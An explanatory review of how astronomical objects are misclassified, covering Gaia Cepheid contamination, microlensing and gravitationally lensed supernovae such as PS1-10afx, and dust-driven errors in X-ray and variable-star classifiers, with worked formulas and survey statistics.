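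To estimate the remaining contamination, Ripepi and colleagues compared the part of the catalogue outside the four neighbouring galaxies with the OGLE, ZTF and Catalina surveys. Of the 5,221 Cepheids in that part, 93 (1.8%) were listed as something else in these surveys. The surveys may have mislabelled some of the 93, and the comparison would miss any false Cepheids absent from all three. The Gaia team also reclassified as Cepheids 327 stars in this part of the sky that earlier catalogues had put in other classes. If the earlier labels were all right, contamination would be about 6%.

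The rise in the purity of Gaia's Cepheid sample, from 67% in DR2 to about 98% in DR3, overstates what the new methods achieved, because the two figures come from different tests. Udalski and colleagues checked the OGLE light curve of each DR2 star in crowded parts of the Milky Way, while Ripepi and colleagues compared DR3 with published labels over most of the sky. DR3 is very probably much cleaner, though nobody applied the same test to both releases.

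Ripepi and colleagues also checked Gaia's classifications against data from TESS, a satellite that looks for planets by watching each field continuously for 27 days. They could classify 2,378 of the 4,690 stars they looked up, and the results agreed strongly with Gaia's. Continuous observations avoid the false periods that arise from nightly ones, but 27 days is too short to see the slow changes that reveal many spotted stars.

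The reference lists also contain errors. Pietrukowicz and colleagues estimated that more than 97% of the 3,352 stars they listed as classical Cepheids were real ones, relying mainly on the shape and stability of the light curves. Ripepi and colleagues examined the first-overtone stars on that list that have good parallaxes but are missing from Gaia's catalogue. Most were too faint to be Cepheids of any kind and are probably binaries. A binary's light curve repeats as steadily as a Cepheid's, so even years of observations may not distinguish the two unless the distance is known.

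Gaia's fourth data release (DR4) came out on 2 December 2026. It covers 66 months, according to ESA's *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*, which gives astronomers almost twice as long a record in which to recognise spotted stars. It also contains more stars that a classifier could mistake for Cepheids. DR4 has more than 400 million variable stars, according to Discover Magazine's *Gaia's New Milky Way Map Charts Nearly 2 Billion Stars* (2026), whereas DR3 provided light curves for nearly 12 million variable sources. With so many more stars to search, the 1–2% estimate for DR3 cannot be assumed to hold for DR4.

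### What a wrong label does to the distance

A type II Cepheid is fainter than a classical Cepheid of the same period. Ripepi and colleagues fitted these relations to stars outside the four neighbouring galaxies, with P in days:

Classical, fundamental mode: W = −2.744 − 3.391 log₁₀(P)

Type II: W = −1.224 − 2.542 log₁₀(P)

Here, W is the absolute magnitude. If an astronomer uses the period-luminosity relation for classical Cepheids on a type II Cepheid, the assumed luminosity is too high by Δ magnitudes and the calculated distance is too large by a factor of 10^(Δ/5).

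| Period | W if classical | W if type II | Difference Δ | Distance too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −2.74 | −1.22 | 1.52 | 2.0 |
| 4 days | −4.79 | −2.75 | 2.03 | 2.5 |
| 10 days | −6.14 | −3.77 | 2.37 | 3.0 |
| 20 days | −7.16 | −4.53 | 2.63 | 3.4 |

The common rule that type II Cepheids are 1.5 to 2 magnitudes fainter than classical Cepheids of the same period holds only up to a period of about four days. A ten-day type II Cepheid with an apparent Wesenheit magnitude of 10 is about 5,700 parsecs away, but the period-luminosity relation for classical Cepheids gives 16,900 parsecs.

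Automatic classifiers rarely confuse classical and type II Cepheids, according to Pietrukowicz and colleagues. They very often label anomalous Cepheids as classical ones, but this causes a smaller error in distance. In the Large Magellanic Cloud, where Ripepi and colleagues had enough anomalous Cepheids to fit a reliable relation between period and brightness, classical Cepheids with a period of one day are 0.79 magnitudes brighter than anomalous ones, so the mistake makes the distance 44% too large. Astronomers can also get the distance wrong if they correctly identify a classical Cepheid but mistake its mode of pulsation. At the same period, a first-overtone star is about half a magnitude brighter than a fundamental-mode one, so treating it as fundamental makes the distance roughly 20% too small.

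Binaries mistaken for Cepheids can be intrinsically even fainter, which makes the error in distance larger. Parallax can reveal the error if the star is close enough, but astronomers often calculate the distance to remote stars by assuming they are Cepheids. They need these remote stars to map the far side of the Milky Way.

A wrong distance also changes the apparent speed of a star. Its motion across the line of sight, in kilometres per second, is

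v = 4.74 μ d

where μ is its yearly movement on the sky in thousandths of an arcsecond and d is its distance in thousands of parsecs. A ten-day type II Cepheid at 3,000 parsecs with μ = 5 moves at 71 kilometres per second. If it is labelled classical, its calculated distance is 8,900 parsecs and its speed is about 212 kilometres per second.

Classical Cepheids normally share the orderly rotation of the Milky Way's disc, so unusual motion can point to a wrong label. *Rogue Ones* (2026) uses motions measured by Gaia for a census of Cepheid orbits and lists classical Cepheids with peculiar motions. Because at least 80% of classical Cepheids have companions that can disturb the fit to their measured positions, the study keeps stars with poor fits and gives their motions larger uncertainties. A peculiar orbit does not prove that a star is mislabelled, because an encounter with other stars can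 also throw a genuine Cepheid out of the disc.

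## Gravitational lensing mistaken for other events

A star or galaxy can act as a lens and magnify a more distant source almost exactly behind it. In microlensing, a single star or another compact body drifts across the line of sight to a background star, which brightens and fades over days or months. A classifier can mistake this for an eruption. In strong lensing, the lens is usually a galaxy, which hardly moves during the life of a supernova behind it, so the magnification stays nearly constant. The supernova may appear as several images, and a classifier can mistake it for a more luminous kind of explosion.

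### Microlensing by a passing star

The brightening depends on how closely the lens and the star line up. Let u be their separation on the sky in units of the Einstein radius, which is the radius of the ring of light that would appear if the alignment were perfect. For a single lens and a point-like star, the star's light increases by the factor

A(u) = (u² + 2) / (u √(u² + 4))

and, if the lens moves in a straight line,

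u(t) = √(u₀² + ((t − t₀) / t_E)²)

Here u₀ is the separation at closest approach, t₀ is the time of closest approach, and t_E is the time the lens takes to move by one Einstein radius. With u₀ = 0.1 and t_E = 20 days, the peak value of A is 2.01 / (0.1 × 2.0025) = 10.0, so the star brightens by 2.5 magnitudes. Twenty days before or after the peak, u is 1.005 and A is 1.34, so the star is 0.3 magnitudes brighter than normal.

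The formula gives the same value at equal times before and after t₀, so the fall mirrors the rise. Gravity bends red and blue light equally, so the star keeps its colour. A second event on the same star is very unlikely, because lensing is rare. At any moment, lenses magnify only about one star in a million towards the centre of the Milky Way and one in ten million over the whole sky, according to *A microlensing search of 700 million VVV light curves* (Husseiniova, McGill and colleagues, 2021).

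### How the signs of microlensing disappear

If the lens is a pair of stars, their combined gravity can produce several peaks, and the light curve need not be symmetric. When the OGLE team trained a random forest on an earlier phase of its survey, it included a separate "exotic" class for binary lenses and for events distorted by Earth's motion (*OGLE-III Microlensing Events and the Structure of the Galactic Bulge*, 2014). Binary microlensing was also one of the hidden classes in PLAsTiCC, a 2018 contest to classify simulated Rubin data (*Real-Time Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Transient Surveys*, 2021).

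Crowded fields cause a different problem, called blending, in which the light of a neighbouring star falls on the same pixels. The lens magnifies only one of the two stars, so the observed increase is

A_obs = (A + g) / (1 + g)

where g is the neighbour's light divided by the lensed star's normal light. Suppose the lensed star is red and its neighbour is blue, with g = 1 in a red filter and g = 9 in a blue one. At A = 10 the pair brightens by a factor of 5.5 (1.9 magnitudes) in red but only 1.9 (0.7 magnitudes) in blue. Its colour therefore changes by 1.2 magnitudes, even though the lens treated both colours alike.

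Gaps in the light curve can also make an eruption look like microlensing. A dwarf nova is a cataclysmic variable with repeated outbursts. *A Machine Learning Classifier for Microlensing in Wide-Field Surveys* (Godines, Bachelet and colleagues, 2020) simulates these outbursts, which take half a day to a day to peak and then usually fade more slowly. A telescope that returns every three days will often miss the rise, and the few remaining points may fit a symmetric curve. Godines and colleagues consider the confusion most likely when a survey uses a single filter, which gives no colour, and has no earlier observations that might show previous outbursts.

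### Which stars classifiers confuse with microlensing

The best-documented confusion is between microlensing events and cataclysmic variables. *Classifying High-cadence Microlensing Light Curves I; Defining Features* (2021) reports a test of four machine-learning classifiers on 3,752 microlensing light curves and 429 from cataclysmic variables. Most missed very few microlensing events but misclassified about 40% of the cataclysmic variables as microlensing, the only other class.

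As with Cepheids, purity depends on how rare the class is. Nine in ten of the light curves in that trial were microlensing events, so a classifier that found them all but mistook 40% of the cataclysmic variables for microlensing would still produce a list about 96% pure. Real surveys contain far more variable stars than microlensing events. If the trial's numbers of microlensing events and cataclysmic variables were swapped, the same classifier would list about 1,500 false events alongside 429 real ones, a purity of 22%.

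Husseiniova and colleagues trained a decision tree for the VVV survey on simulated microlensing, simulated cataclysmic variables and real light curves that were nearly flat. They left out Cepheids and RR Lyrae stars because almost ten years of data should show that these repeat. Several of the tree's features measured how well the microlensing formula fitted each light curve, both during the event and outside it. The tree recognised 97% of the simulated events, but this figure doesn't measure what share of its candidates were real. The team inspected the candidates by eye before publishing 1,959 of them.

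Other classifiers use the colour of the star before it brightened. In a test on alerts from the Gaia satellite, *Early recognition of Microlensing Events from Archival Photometry with Machine Learning Methods* (2022) required a probability of at least 85% and recovered 11 of 33 known microlensing events. The classifier put the other 22 in wrong classes, but always with a probability below 85%, so the threshold rejected those errors. The hardest stars to tell apart from microlensing events were reddened Be stars, which are hot stars that shed discs of gas and vary irregularly.

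### A type Ia supernova that looks superluminous

Gravitational lensing with a magnification of μ makes a source appear 2.5 log₁₀ μ magnitudes brighter. For μ = 30 that is 3.7 magnitudes, so a type Ia supernova with an absolute magnitude of −19.3 appears to have an absolute magnitude of −23.0. Astronomers commonly call a supernova superluminous if it is brighter than −21, and a magnification of about five is enough to make a type Ia appear that bright.

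The size of the error also depends on which galaxy's distance astronomers use. They derive the distance to a remote galaxy from its redshift z, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. All wavelengths and durations grow by a factor of 1 + z. The lens galaxy is closer than the supernova and often easier to see, so anyone unaware of the lens may mistake that galaxy for the supernova's host.

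Another example is a type Ia supernova at z = 1.39, again magnified 30 times, behind a galaxy at z = 0.4. In a standard cosmological model, the supernova's luminosity distance is about 4.6 times the galaxy's, so using the galaxy's distance makes the supernova seem 3.3 magnitudes less luminous. The table ignores a smaller correction for the part of the spectrum that each filter records.

| Redshift used | Magnification removed? | Absolute magnitude | Apparent class |
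|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (supernova) | Yes | −19.3 | Type Ia |
| 1.39 (supernova) | No | −23.0 | Superluminous |
| 0.4 (lens galaxy) | No | −19.7 | Slightly bright type Ia |

If the lens galaxy's redshift is used for the supernova, the underestimated distance nearly cancels the unrecognized magnification. The inferred luminosity would then look close to normal for a type Ia, so the label "type Ia" would be right even though the distance was badly wrong. The supernova would still be redder than a type Ia at z = 0.4 and would evolve 1.7 times more slowly.

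When the magnification is larger, the excess brightness is noticeable, and astronomers use it to find lenses. They assume the nearest galaxy is the host and look for transients too bright for its distance. *How to Find Gravitationally Lensed Type Ia Supernovae* (2016) identifies active galactic nuclei as the main contaminant, because some are brighter than absolute magnitude −20 and have light curves like a supernova's. Errors in redshifts estimated from galaxy colours also produce false candidates. If a galaxy at z = 0.1 is estimated to be at z = 0.25, an ordinary type Ia supernova in it seems 2.2 magnitudes too luminous. *Candidate strongly lensed type Ia supernovae in the Zwicky Transient Facility archive* (2024) notes that some of its own candidates are probably errors of this kind, and that unusually luminous supernovae can also look like lensed ones.

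### When the images overlap

Light from the separate images travels along different paths and arrives at different times. If the telescope cannot separate two images, it records their sum,

F(t) = μ₁ f(t) + μ₂ f(t − Δt)

where f is the light curve without a lens, μ₁ and μ₂ are the magnifications, and Δt is the delay. A delay of a day or so hardly alters the shape. If the delay is comparable to the width of the peak, the sum is broader than either curve, which could make an ordinary supernova resemble the slow superluminous kind. A longer delay can produce a shoulder or a second peak.

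*Finding Strongly Lensed Supernovae from Blended Light Curves* (2026) describes a search for this pattern that estimates the delay and relative brightness of two copies without assuming any type of supernova. The method's developers tested it on type Ia supernovae known to be unlensed and propose it as a first filter before taking spectra or sharper images. By design, it cannot recognise a lensed supernova whose light curve has kept its normal shape.

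### The case of PS1-10afx

The Pan-STARRS1 survey in Hawaii detected PS1-10afx on 31 August 2010. The object was clear in the i and z filters but not in g or r, and this unusual redness prompted the team to take spectra. The spectra gave a redshift of 1.388, at which the object would be as luminous as almost any known supernova. In *PS1-10afx at z=1.388*, Chornock, Berger and colleagues (2013) announced it as a new type of superluminous supernova.

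They also reported that it fitted the classification poorly. It rose in about 12 days, faster than any known superluminous supernova, and its temperature was near 6,800 K, much cooler than others without hydrogen. Its spectrum looked more like that of an ordinary stripped-envelope supernova, and its galaxy was massive, not a dwarf. The team considered three energy sources (radioactive nickel, a rapidly spinning magnetised neutron star and a shock emerging from dense gas), but none could explain all the observations.

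In *Extraordinary Magnification of the Ordinary Type Ia Supernova PS1-10afx* (2013), Quimby, Werner and colleagues compared the published spectra with 387 templates of known supernovae and found that normal type Ia supernovae matched best. Chornock and colleagues had rejected that class partly because they attributed some of the light to the supernova that Quimby and colleagues assigned to its galaxy. The light curve also fitted a type Ia, except that it was 3.72 magnitudes too bright, which implies a magnification of about 31.

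The excess was the same in every filter and lasted at least two months. Its duration ruled out microlensing by a star in the Milky Way, because the magnification would have changed within weeks. Chornock and colleagues had pointed out that there was no sign of a galaxy cluster that could act as a lens. Quimby and colleagues suggested a smaller lens hidden in front of the host galaxy. Astronomers could test this because the lens would remain after the supernova faded.

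Quimby, Oguri and colleagues observed the position with the Keck I telescope in September 2013 and found a second galaxy at z = 1.117, which they reported in *Detection of the Gravitational Lens Magnifying a Type Ia Supernova* (2014). Earlier observers had missed this galaxy because the host's younger stars outshone it at most wavelengths. The team's simulations put the supernova's images less than 0.12 arcseconds apart, with delays of under 1.3 days, so neither separate images nor a distorted light curve would have revealed the lens.

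People mislabeled PS1-10afx as a superluminous supernova without using a learned classifier, even though they had spectra and a correct redshift. According to *Zooming In on the Progenitors of Superluminous Supernovae With the HST* (2014), PS1-10afx entered a Hubble Space Telescope sample of superluminous-supernova hosts because of that label. Hubble photographed the galaxy in October 2013, months after the lensing explanation had appeared.

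Quimby and colleagues proposed using colour to catch such cases earlier. Magnification brings very distant supernovae within a survey's reach, and their redshift makes them look red. PS1-10afx had an r − i colour of about 1.7 near its peak, while unlensed supernovae bright enough for Pan-STARRS1 to detect stay below 0.5. In simulations reported in *Rapid identification of lensed type Ia supernovae with color-magnitude selection* (2024), fewer than 0.05% of unlensed core-collapse supernovae passed a test based on colour and brightness.

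### Discoveries in 2025 and 2026

Astronomers know of only six supernovae lensed by individual galaxies, according to the October 2026 count in *Extreme Stellar Death and Galaxy Feedback at z = 2* (2026). Four are type Ia, including PS1-10afx and SN 2026ngr.

SN 2025wny really is superluminous, but a gravitational lens made it look brighter still. It appeared in late August 2025 beside a galaxy at z = 0.375. Johansson, Perley and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of SN 2025wny*, flagged it within a day because it was too bright for a type Ia supernova at that distance. It also lay one arcsecond from a catalogued lens candidate. The first spectrum was almost featureless, and the second had broad features that matched no visible-light template. A third, in October, gave z = 2.011, so the features seen in visible light had been emitted in the ultraviolet. They matched ultraviolet spectra of superluminous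 supernovae. Without a correction for the lens, the peak absolute magnitude would be −25.8. Johansson and colleagues estimate that the lens magnified the brightest image 20 to 50 times, so ignoring it would overestimate the luminosity by that factor but would not change the classification.

*A Natural ≳100× Telescope* (Lemon, Goobar and colleagues, 2026) describes SN 2025mkn, a type II supernova at z = 1.371. An automatic comparison with catalogued galaxies used the lens galaxy's estimated redshift, which gave the supernova an absolute magnitude of −22.4. Narrow absorption lines then showed that it was much farther away, so its absolute magnitude would be about −25, several magnitudes brighter than the most extreme superluminous supernovae. The team also looked for radio emission, in case it was a fast blue transient like AT 2018cow, and detected none. The James Webb Space Telescope later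 recorded broad hydrogen lines and a faint second image. If the supernova resembled a well-studied nearby type II, the magnification was about 250. Type II supernovae differ in peak brightness by about a magnitude, so that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

### What learned classifiers do with lensed supernovae

No published study appears to have run a general supernova classifier on lensed supernovae that were absent from its training data and counted the labels it assigned. The closest evidence concerns other luminous or distant objects, and it is mixed.

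*Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2026) reports a classifier that recognised all four superluminous supernovae in its sample but gave the same label to a tidal disruption event, a class missing from its training data. A lensed type Ia supernova could get that label for the same reason if the classifier treated its high apparent luminosity as intrinsic, although one misclassified event is limited evidence.

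Classifiers that don't use redshift can make the opposite error. *The Impact of Host Galaxy Properties on Supernova Classification with Hierarchical Labels* (2026) compares three classifiers that together labelled about 150 objects superluminous. All three agreed on only one, which is probably an active galactic nucleus. The newest classifier labelled a superluminous supernova at z = 2.026 a type Ia, although it was the most distant and brightest object in its sample. A classifier that doesn't use redshift might label a lensed type Ia correctly, but that would be little evidence that it had recognised the object.

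If a program rescales every light curve to the same peak brightness, it removes any constant magnification, and a lensed supernova like PS1-10afx looks the same as an unlensed type Ia at the same redshift. The training set may contain few type Ia supernovae that distant, because most are too faint to detect without a lens. If the program instead uses an absolute magnitude calculated from the distance to the apparent host galaxy, the magnification still affects the result, and the distance may also be wrong.

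Much more work has gone into networks trained specifically to find lensed supernovae. Researchers train these networks on simulations because there are too few real examples. In *HOLISMOKES XVII*, Bag and Cañameras (2025) trained a network on series of simulated images in several filters. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.01%, it found at least about 60% of lensed type Ia supernovae by the seventh observation and 70% by the ninth. Quimby and colleagues estimate that unlensed supernovae outnumber lensed type Ia by a few thousand to one. If the ratio is 3,000 to one and the simulated rates hold on real data, the network would produce about one false candidate for every two lensed type Ia supernovae it finds by the seventh observation.

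Even a low error rate can make false candidates outnumber real lensed supernovae. In *Detecting Strongly-Lensed Supernovae in Wide-field Space Telescope Imaging via Deep Learning*, Kirmani, Karki and colleagues (2025) used one image per object and correctly identified 99% of simulated lensed supernovae, but only 90% of single ones. If there were 3,000 single supernovae for every lensed one, mislabelling just 1% of them as lensed would produce 30 false candidates for every real one.

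These networks depend mainly on detecting more than one image. *HOLISMOKES XXI* (2026) reports that confusion is most likely for a supernova with two images, when they are not clearly separate or only one has appeared. Most of the lenses that an earlier network missed had a small Einstein radius and low magnification, according to *AI-driven spatio-temporal engine for finding gravitationally lensed type Ia supernovae* (2021). PS1-10afx was highly magnified, but its images were so close together that a network of this kind might have missed it too.

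## Dust that changes an object's apparent class

Fine dust between the stars absorbs and scatters light. The resulting extinction, the term A in the distance relation given earlier, is larger for blue light than for red. Astronomers measure this reddening with two filters, B (blue) and V (yellow-green). The colour excess, E(B − V), is the observed B − V colour minus the colour the object would have without dust. It is proportional to the extinction in V:

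A_V = R_V × E(B − V)

R_V depends mainly on the size of the dust grains. *Classifying Unidentified X-ray Sources in the Chandra Source Catalog* (Yang, Hare and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard Milky Way value of 3.1, which gives the following results.

| E(B − V) | A_V | Share of V light that gets through | Distance too large by a factor of, if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 75% | 1.15 |
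| 0.32 | 1.0 | 40% | 1.58 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 6% | 4.2 |
| 3.0 | 9.3 | 0.02% | 72 |

Overlooking one magnitude of extinction makes a distance estimate 1.58 times too large. A correction that uses the standard R_V of 3.1 can also be too small, because R_V exceeds 5 in some dense clouds. If E(B − V) is 1 and the true R_V is 5, the standard correction misses 1.9 magnitudes of extinction, and the distance estimate is still 2.4 times too large.

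### Which features dust changes

Dust whose dimming is constant over time adds the same number of magnitudes to every measurement through a given filter. This changes a variable star's colour and apparent luminosity but not its period or amplitude. If dust dims a Type Ia supernova with an absolute magnitude of −19.3 by 3.1 magnitudes, the supernova appears to reach only −16.2, which is normal for a Type II supernova. Maps of the Milky Way's dust allow a partial correction, but they do not include dust in the supernova's own galaxy. Dust can also dim the start and end of the light curve below the detection limit, leaving the classifier with fewer data points.

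Interstellar matter absorbs X-rays too, especially those of low energy. Yang and colleagues estimate the amount of absorbing gas from the extinction:

N_H = 2.21 × 10²¹ A_V

X-ray classifiers often use hardness ratios, (H − S) / (H + S), where H and S are a source's brightness in a higher and a lower energy band. A source with H = S = 100 has a ratio of 0. X-ray absorption increases with N_H, the number of hydrogen atoms in a column one square centimetre wide between the source and the telescope. If absorption removes 20% of H and 80% of S, the ratio rises to 0.6, and the source may resemble a different class.

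### X-ray "galaxies" in the disc of the Milky Way

*Classification of 4XMM-DR9 Sources by Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and Wu, 2021) sorted 550,124 sources from the European X-ray satellite XMM-Newton into stars, galaxies and quasars, which are very luminous active galactic nuclei. The classifiers were trained on 3,558 stars, 7,203 galaxies and 21,040 quasars with known spectra. One classifier used only six X-ray features: brightness, four hardness ratios and extent, which shows whether the source is larger than a point. It correctly classified 77.8% of sources in parts of the training set held back for testing. It did worse on galaxies, finding 40.4% of them, and 66.0% of its galaxy labels were correct.

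In *Galaxies in the zone of avoidance*, Marchant Cortés, Nilo Castellón and colleagues (2024) checked the classifier's labels in a 55-by-4-degree strip of the southern disc imaged by the infrared VVV survey. Of the 15,423 X-ray sources in the strip, the classifier had labelled 9,726 as galaxies, 4,031 as quasars and 1,666 as stars.

The team first compared the 9,726 supposed galaxies with a catalogue of 5,563 galaxies that astronomers had confirmed by eye in VVV images. Only four matched to within 1.3 arcseconds. One more source matched a galaxy in an older catalogue.

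The team next compared the X-ray sources with all 177.8 million sources that software had found in the VVV images. This produced 3,229 matches, including the four galaxies. The other 3,225 were objects in the Milky Way, nearly all starlike points. Of the remaining 6,497 X-ray sources, 732 matched an earlier VVV catalogue, mostly at the positions of bright stars. The last 5,765 had no match in any catalogue the team searched, so astronomers inspected their positions in five infrared filters.

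| What the infrared images showed | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded field of stars | 3,243 | 56% |
| Star at the centre | 1,008 | 17% |
| Nothing detectable at the centre | 971 | 17% |
| Small group of stars | 266 | 5% |
| Saturated bright star | 153 | 3% |
| Other, such as star-forming regions | 124 | 2% |

The team recognised no galaxies among them. It also inspected every source with a galaxy probability above 0.95, about 9% of the 9,726, and reported that all were bright stars. The five sources that matched known galaxies had galaxy probabilities of only 0.55 to 0.78.

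Marchant Cortés and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the training set, which contained few galaxies behind the disc. Most of the training galaxies were large, bright galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, and their light had passed through little dust. The team recommends transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one kind of data to another.

### Why the exact error rate is unknown

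Only five of the 9,726 objects labelled as galaxies were confirmed, but the other 9,721 labels may still be correct. Marchant Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that dust could hide a faint galaxy from VVV while its high-energy X-rays still reach XMM-Newton. Their extinction map has contours at 11 to 25 magnitudes in V, and although extinction in the infrared K filter is only about a tenth as large, that is enough to hide such a galaxy. This possibility applies most obviously to the 971 positions where the images showed nothing.

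The matches with stars are also weak evidence. VVV detected so many sources that a randomly placed circle in the strip with a radius of 1.3 arcseconds contains at least one about 28% of the time. The X-ray sources had a match 33% of the time, so most of these matches could be coincidences. XMM-Newton's positions are typically accurate to only about 2 arcseconds, so the search radius could also have excluded true counterparts. The four matches with confirmed galaxies are more convincing, since chance would produce only about 0.1 such matches.

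It is also uncertain whether all the high-probability sources were stars. The team examined five regions where supposed galaxies cluster. In one, 562 of them follow the shell of a supernova remnant, the expanding gas left by an exploded star. The team concluded that the X-rays in these regions probably come from extended structures in the Milky Way. At least 340 of the roughly 875 sources with probabilities above 0.95 lie in four of these regions. If the gas emits the X-rays, a bright star at the same position is not the source.

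The proportion of sources labelled as galaxies is further evidence against those labels, and it does not depend on matching positions. The classifier labelled 35% of XMM-Newton sources as galaxies over the whole sky but 63% in the disc, where stars and other Milky Way objects are most common. Its median probability for those labels hardly changed, from 0.657 to 0.664, so the probabilities did not indicate that the sources were unusual. The galaxy labels are therefore unreliable in the disc, although the fraction that are wrong is unknown.

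Dust is probably not the only cause. Even when the classifier was tested on its own training set, which should favour it, a third of its galaxy labels were wrong. None of its three classes covered supernova remnants either, so these were novel objects for it. In the training data, galaxies tended to be more extended in X-rays than stars and quasars, so a remnant's glowing gas could have looked most like a galaxy.

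### Preparing classifiers for dusty directions

Yang and colleagues faced the same shortage in a training set of 2,941 sources from NASA's Chandra X-ray telescope. More than 99% of its active galactic nuclei lay over 10 degrees from the plane of the Milky Way, so the team simulated the effect of dust. For each source to be classified, their program looks up the extinction in that direction, dims and reddens the training nuclei by that amount, and reduces their X-ray brightness to match. It also deletes any magnitude that becomes too faint for the survey to detect. To save time, the team grouped sources with similar extinction into about 2,000 bins.

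*Multi-wavelength study of HESS J1741-302* (2015) had already used this approach for a single direction in the sky, applying absorption equivalent to about 6.7 magnitudes of extinction in the V band. *A Multiwavelength Machine-learning Approach to Classifying X-ray Sources* (2024) extends artificial dust to rarer classes, drawing the amounts from those observed in the training set.

Reddening the training objects avoids an error that can arise from correcting each new source for dust. A dust map usually gives the total reddening along a line of sight through the Milky Way, which is right for a distant galaxy but too much for a star in front of most of the dust. If the map gives E(B − V) = 1 and the star has almost no dust in front of it, the correction makes the star 3.1 magnitudes too bright and one magnitude too blue. The method of Yang and colleagues avoids this by applying the full reddening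 only to active galactic nuclei, which lie behind all of the Milky Way's dust.

In cross-validation, Yang and colleagues' classifier recovered more than 98% of active galactic nuclei among its confident labels. But nearly all of these nuclei were in clear parts of the sky, so the figure does not measure how well the classifier works behind the disc. Yang and colleagues warn that it may perform worse on sources unlike the training set.

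Spectra provide a more direct test. In *Finding Quasars Behind the Galactic Plane*, Huo, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a transfer-learning search trained on simulated quasars with the colours and magnitudes expected behind the Milky Way. The search also used Gaia measurements to reject objects that moved like stars. Huo and colleagues report a success rate of 85% for the 230 candidates whose spectra astronomers then took. *Finding Quasars behind the Galactic Plane. II* (2022) reports that the campaign confirmed 204 quasars in total. The success rate applies to candidates within 20 degrees of the plane and may not hold in the much dustier strip within 2 degrees that Marchant Cortés and colleagues studied. It also doesn't measure how many quasars the search missed.

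Huo and colleagues also found signs of the opposite error, quasars taken for stars. They examined the spectra of 3,030 objects within 20 degrees of the Galactic plane. Each was either a quasar candidate or had a spectrum that a program labelled "quasar". Of these objects, 576 had entered the survey as stars, young stars or other stellar candidates. The team confirmed 1,982 quasars in all.

Two recent X-ray classifiers still have few examples from behind the Galactic disc. In *Finding Quasars behind the Galactic Plane. IV*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest mostly on sources far from the plane and used a dust map to correct the sources' visible-light magnitudes. The abstract reports 1,060 quasar candidates within 20 degrees of the plane, but the introduction gives 863. The team had taken spectra of only two high-confidence candidates, and both were quasars. The classifier's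 inputs include each source's position relative to the plane, so it could learn to associate positions near the plane with stars, partly because past quasar surveys avoided that region.

*Explainable machine learning classification of Chandra X-ray sources* (2026) found almost all its active galactic nuclei away from the Galactic plane and attributed this to absorption. But deep Chandra observations have detected many active galactic nuclei through the Galactic disc, so the classifier may also have mislabelled some that lie behind it.

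### Stars that make their own dust

R Coronae Borealis stars are rare giants with much carbon and little hydrogen. They occasionally produce clouds of carbon dust that can dim them by eight magnitudes, a factor of about 1,600, within weeks. Recovery can take years. The dust changes the shape of the light curve, so the star is easy to recognise if the survey records a clear fade and recovery.

In *Discovery of Bright Galactic R Coronae Borealis and DY Persei Variables*, Miller, Richards and colleagues (2012) searched 50,124 variable stars with a 28-class random forest. They had only 17 R Coronae Borealis stars for training. They removed each in turn, retrained the forest and ranked the removed star against the unlabelled ones. Eight of the 17 ranked in the top three, but the star R Coronae Borealis itself ranked only 34th.

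ES Aquilae, another member of the class, ranked 901st. It had faded at least six times in about ten years, and by chance the fades lined up fairly well when the software folded the light curve on a period of 397 days. The forest confused it with Miras and semiregular variables, red giants that pulsate over months or years. SV Sagittae ranked 859th because its measurements contained a false period of one day.

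Miller and colleagues then inspected all 472 stars with a class probability above 0.1, a threshold that ES Aquilae and SV Sagittae had not met. They took spectra of the 15 best candidates and confirmed four R Coronae Borealis stars and four DY Persei stars, which are cooler carbon stars with more symmetrical fades. The low threshold let them find these eight, but it also meant inspecting hundreds of ordinary pulsating stars.

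The ASAS-SN survey's automatic classifier did not assign stars to the R Coronae Borealis class. *The ASAS-SN Catalog of Variable Stars II* (2018) generally kept the existing labels of known R Coronae Borealis stars, and two new candidates turned up among its semiregular and irregular variables. In a separate search, Shields, Jayasinghe and colleagues inspected several thousand light curves by eye. Their paper, *An All-Sky Search For R Coronae Borealis Stars in ASAS-SN* (2018), reported 19 candidates, including those two and another that had been catalogued as a Mira.

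Shields and colleagues chose stars for inspection by looking for infrared brightnesses like those of 93 supposed members of the class, allowing for different distances and amounts of dust. One of these reference stars matched 235,000 sources. It was actually an ordinary cool giant, which *Discovery of Five New R Coronae Borealis Stars* had listed with E(B − V) = 3.0, or 9.3 magnitudes of extinction in V. At least seven other reference stars were also misclassified. The team eventually dropped 24 of the 93, some only because they matched too many sources.

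Later classifiers have included R Coronae Borealis stars, but people still had to check the results. *Gaia Data Release 3* (2022), which sorts 12.4 million variable sources into 25 classes, lists 153 of these stars after visual inspection. The main contaminants were long-period variables, which include Miras, and more R Coronae Borealis stars may be misclassified as long-period variables.

The boundary of the DY Persei class is uncertain. In *The Optical Gravitational Lensing Experiment. The OGLE-III Catalog of Variable Stars. V*, Soszyński, Udalski and colleagues (2009) found at least 600 candidates in the Large Magellanic Cloud. The candidates' properties merged smoothly with those of other carbon-rich long-period variables, so labeling a DY Persei star a "long-period variable" may not be an error.

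### Dips that fit no standard class

Many young stars still have a disc of gas and dust. When clumps near the disc's inner edge pass in front of the star, the star's brightness can dip for about a day. Astronomers call such stars dippers. In some, the dips recur at roughly the star's rotation period but vary in depth, so a classifier may mistake them for spotted stars or eclipsing binaries. Infrared measurements help distinguish dippers because warm dust in the disc glows at those wavelengths.

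Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852) shows no such sign of a young disc. NASA's Kepler satellite recorded irregular dips in its brightness of up to about 22%, whereas a Jupiter-sized planet would block less than 1% of the star's light. Kepler's automatic planet search looked for at least three regularly spaced dips, so it was poorly suited to this star. Volunteers in the Planet Hunters project noticed the star while looking through light curves by eye, and Tabetha Boyajian and colleagues described it in 2016. During new dips in 2017, the star lost more blue light than red. Fine dust would cause this difference, but a solid object would block both colours equally.

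The VVV team uses the name "What Is This?", or WIT, for objects it cannot classify. One of them, VVV-WIT-08, is a giant star that lost about 97% of its light in 2012, during a dip that lasted a few hundred days. The dip was almost equally deep in visible and infrared light, whereas a thin cloud of fine dust would have dimmed visible light more. An opaque disc around an unseen companion could explain it. Astronomers have seen only one dip, so an eclipsing-binary classifier that needs repeated dips could not confirm this explanation.

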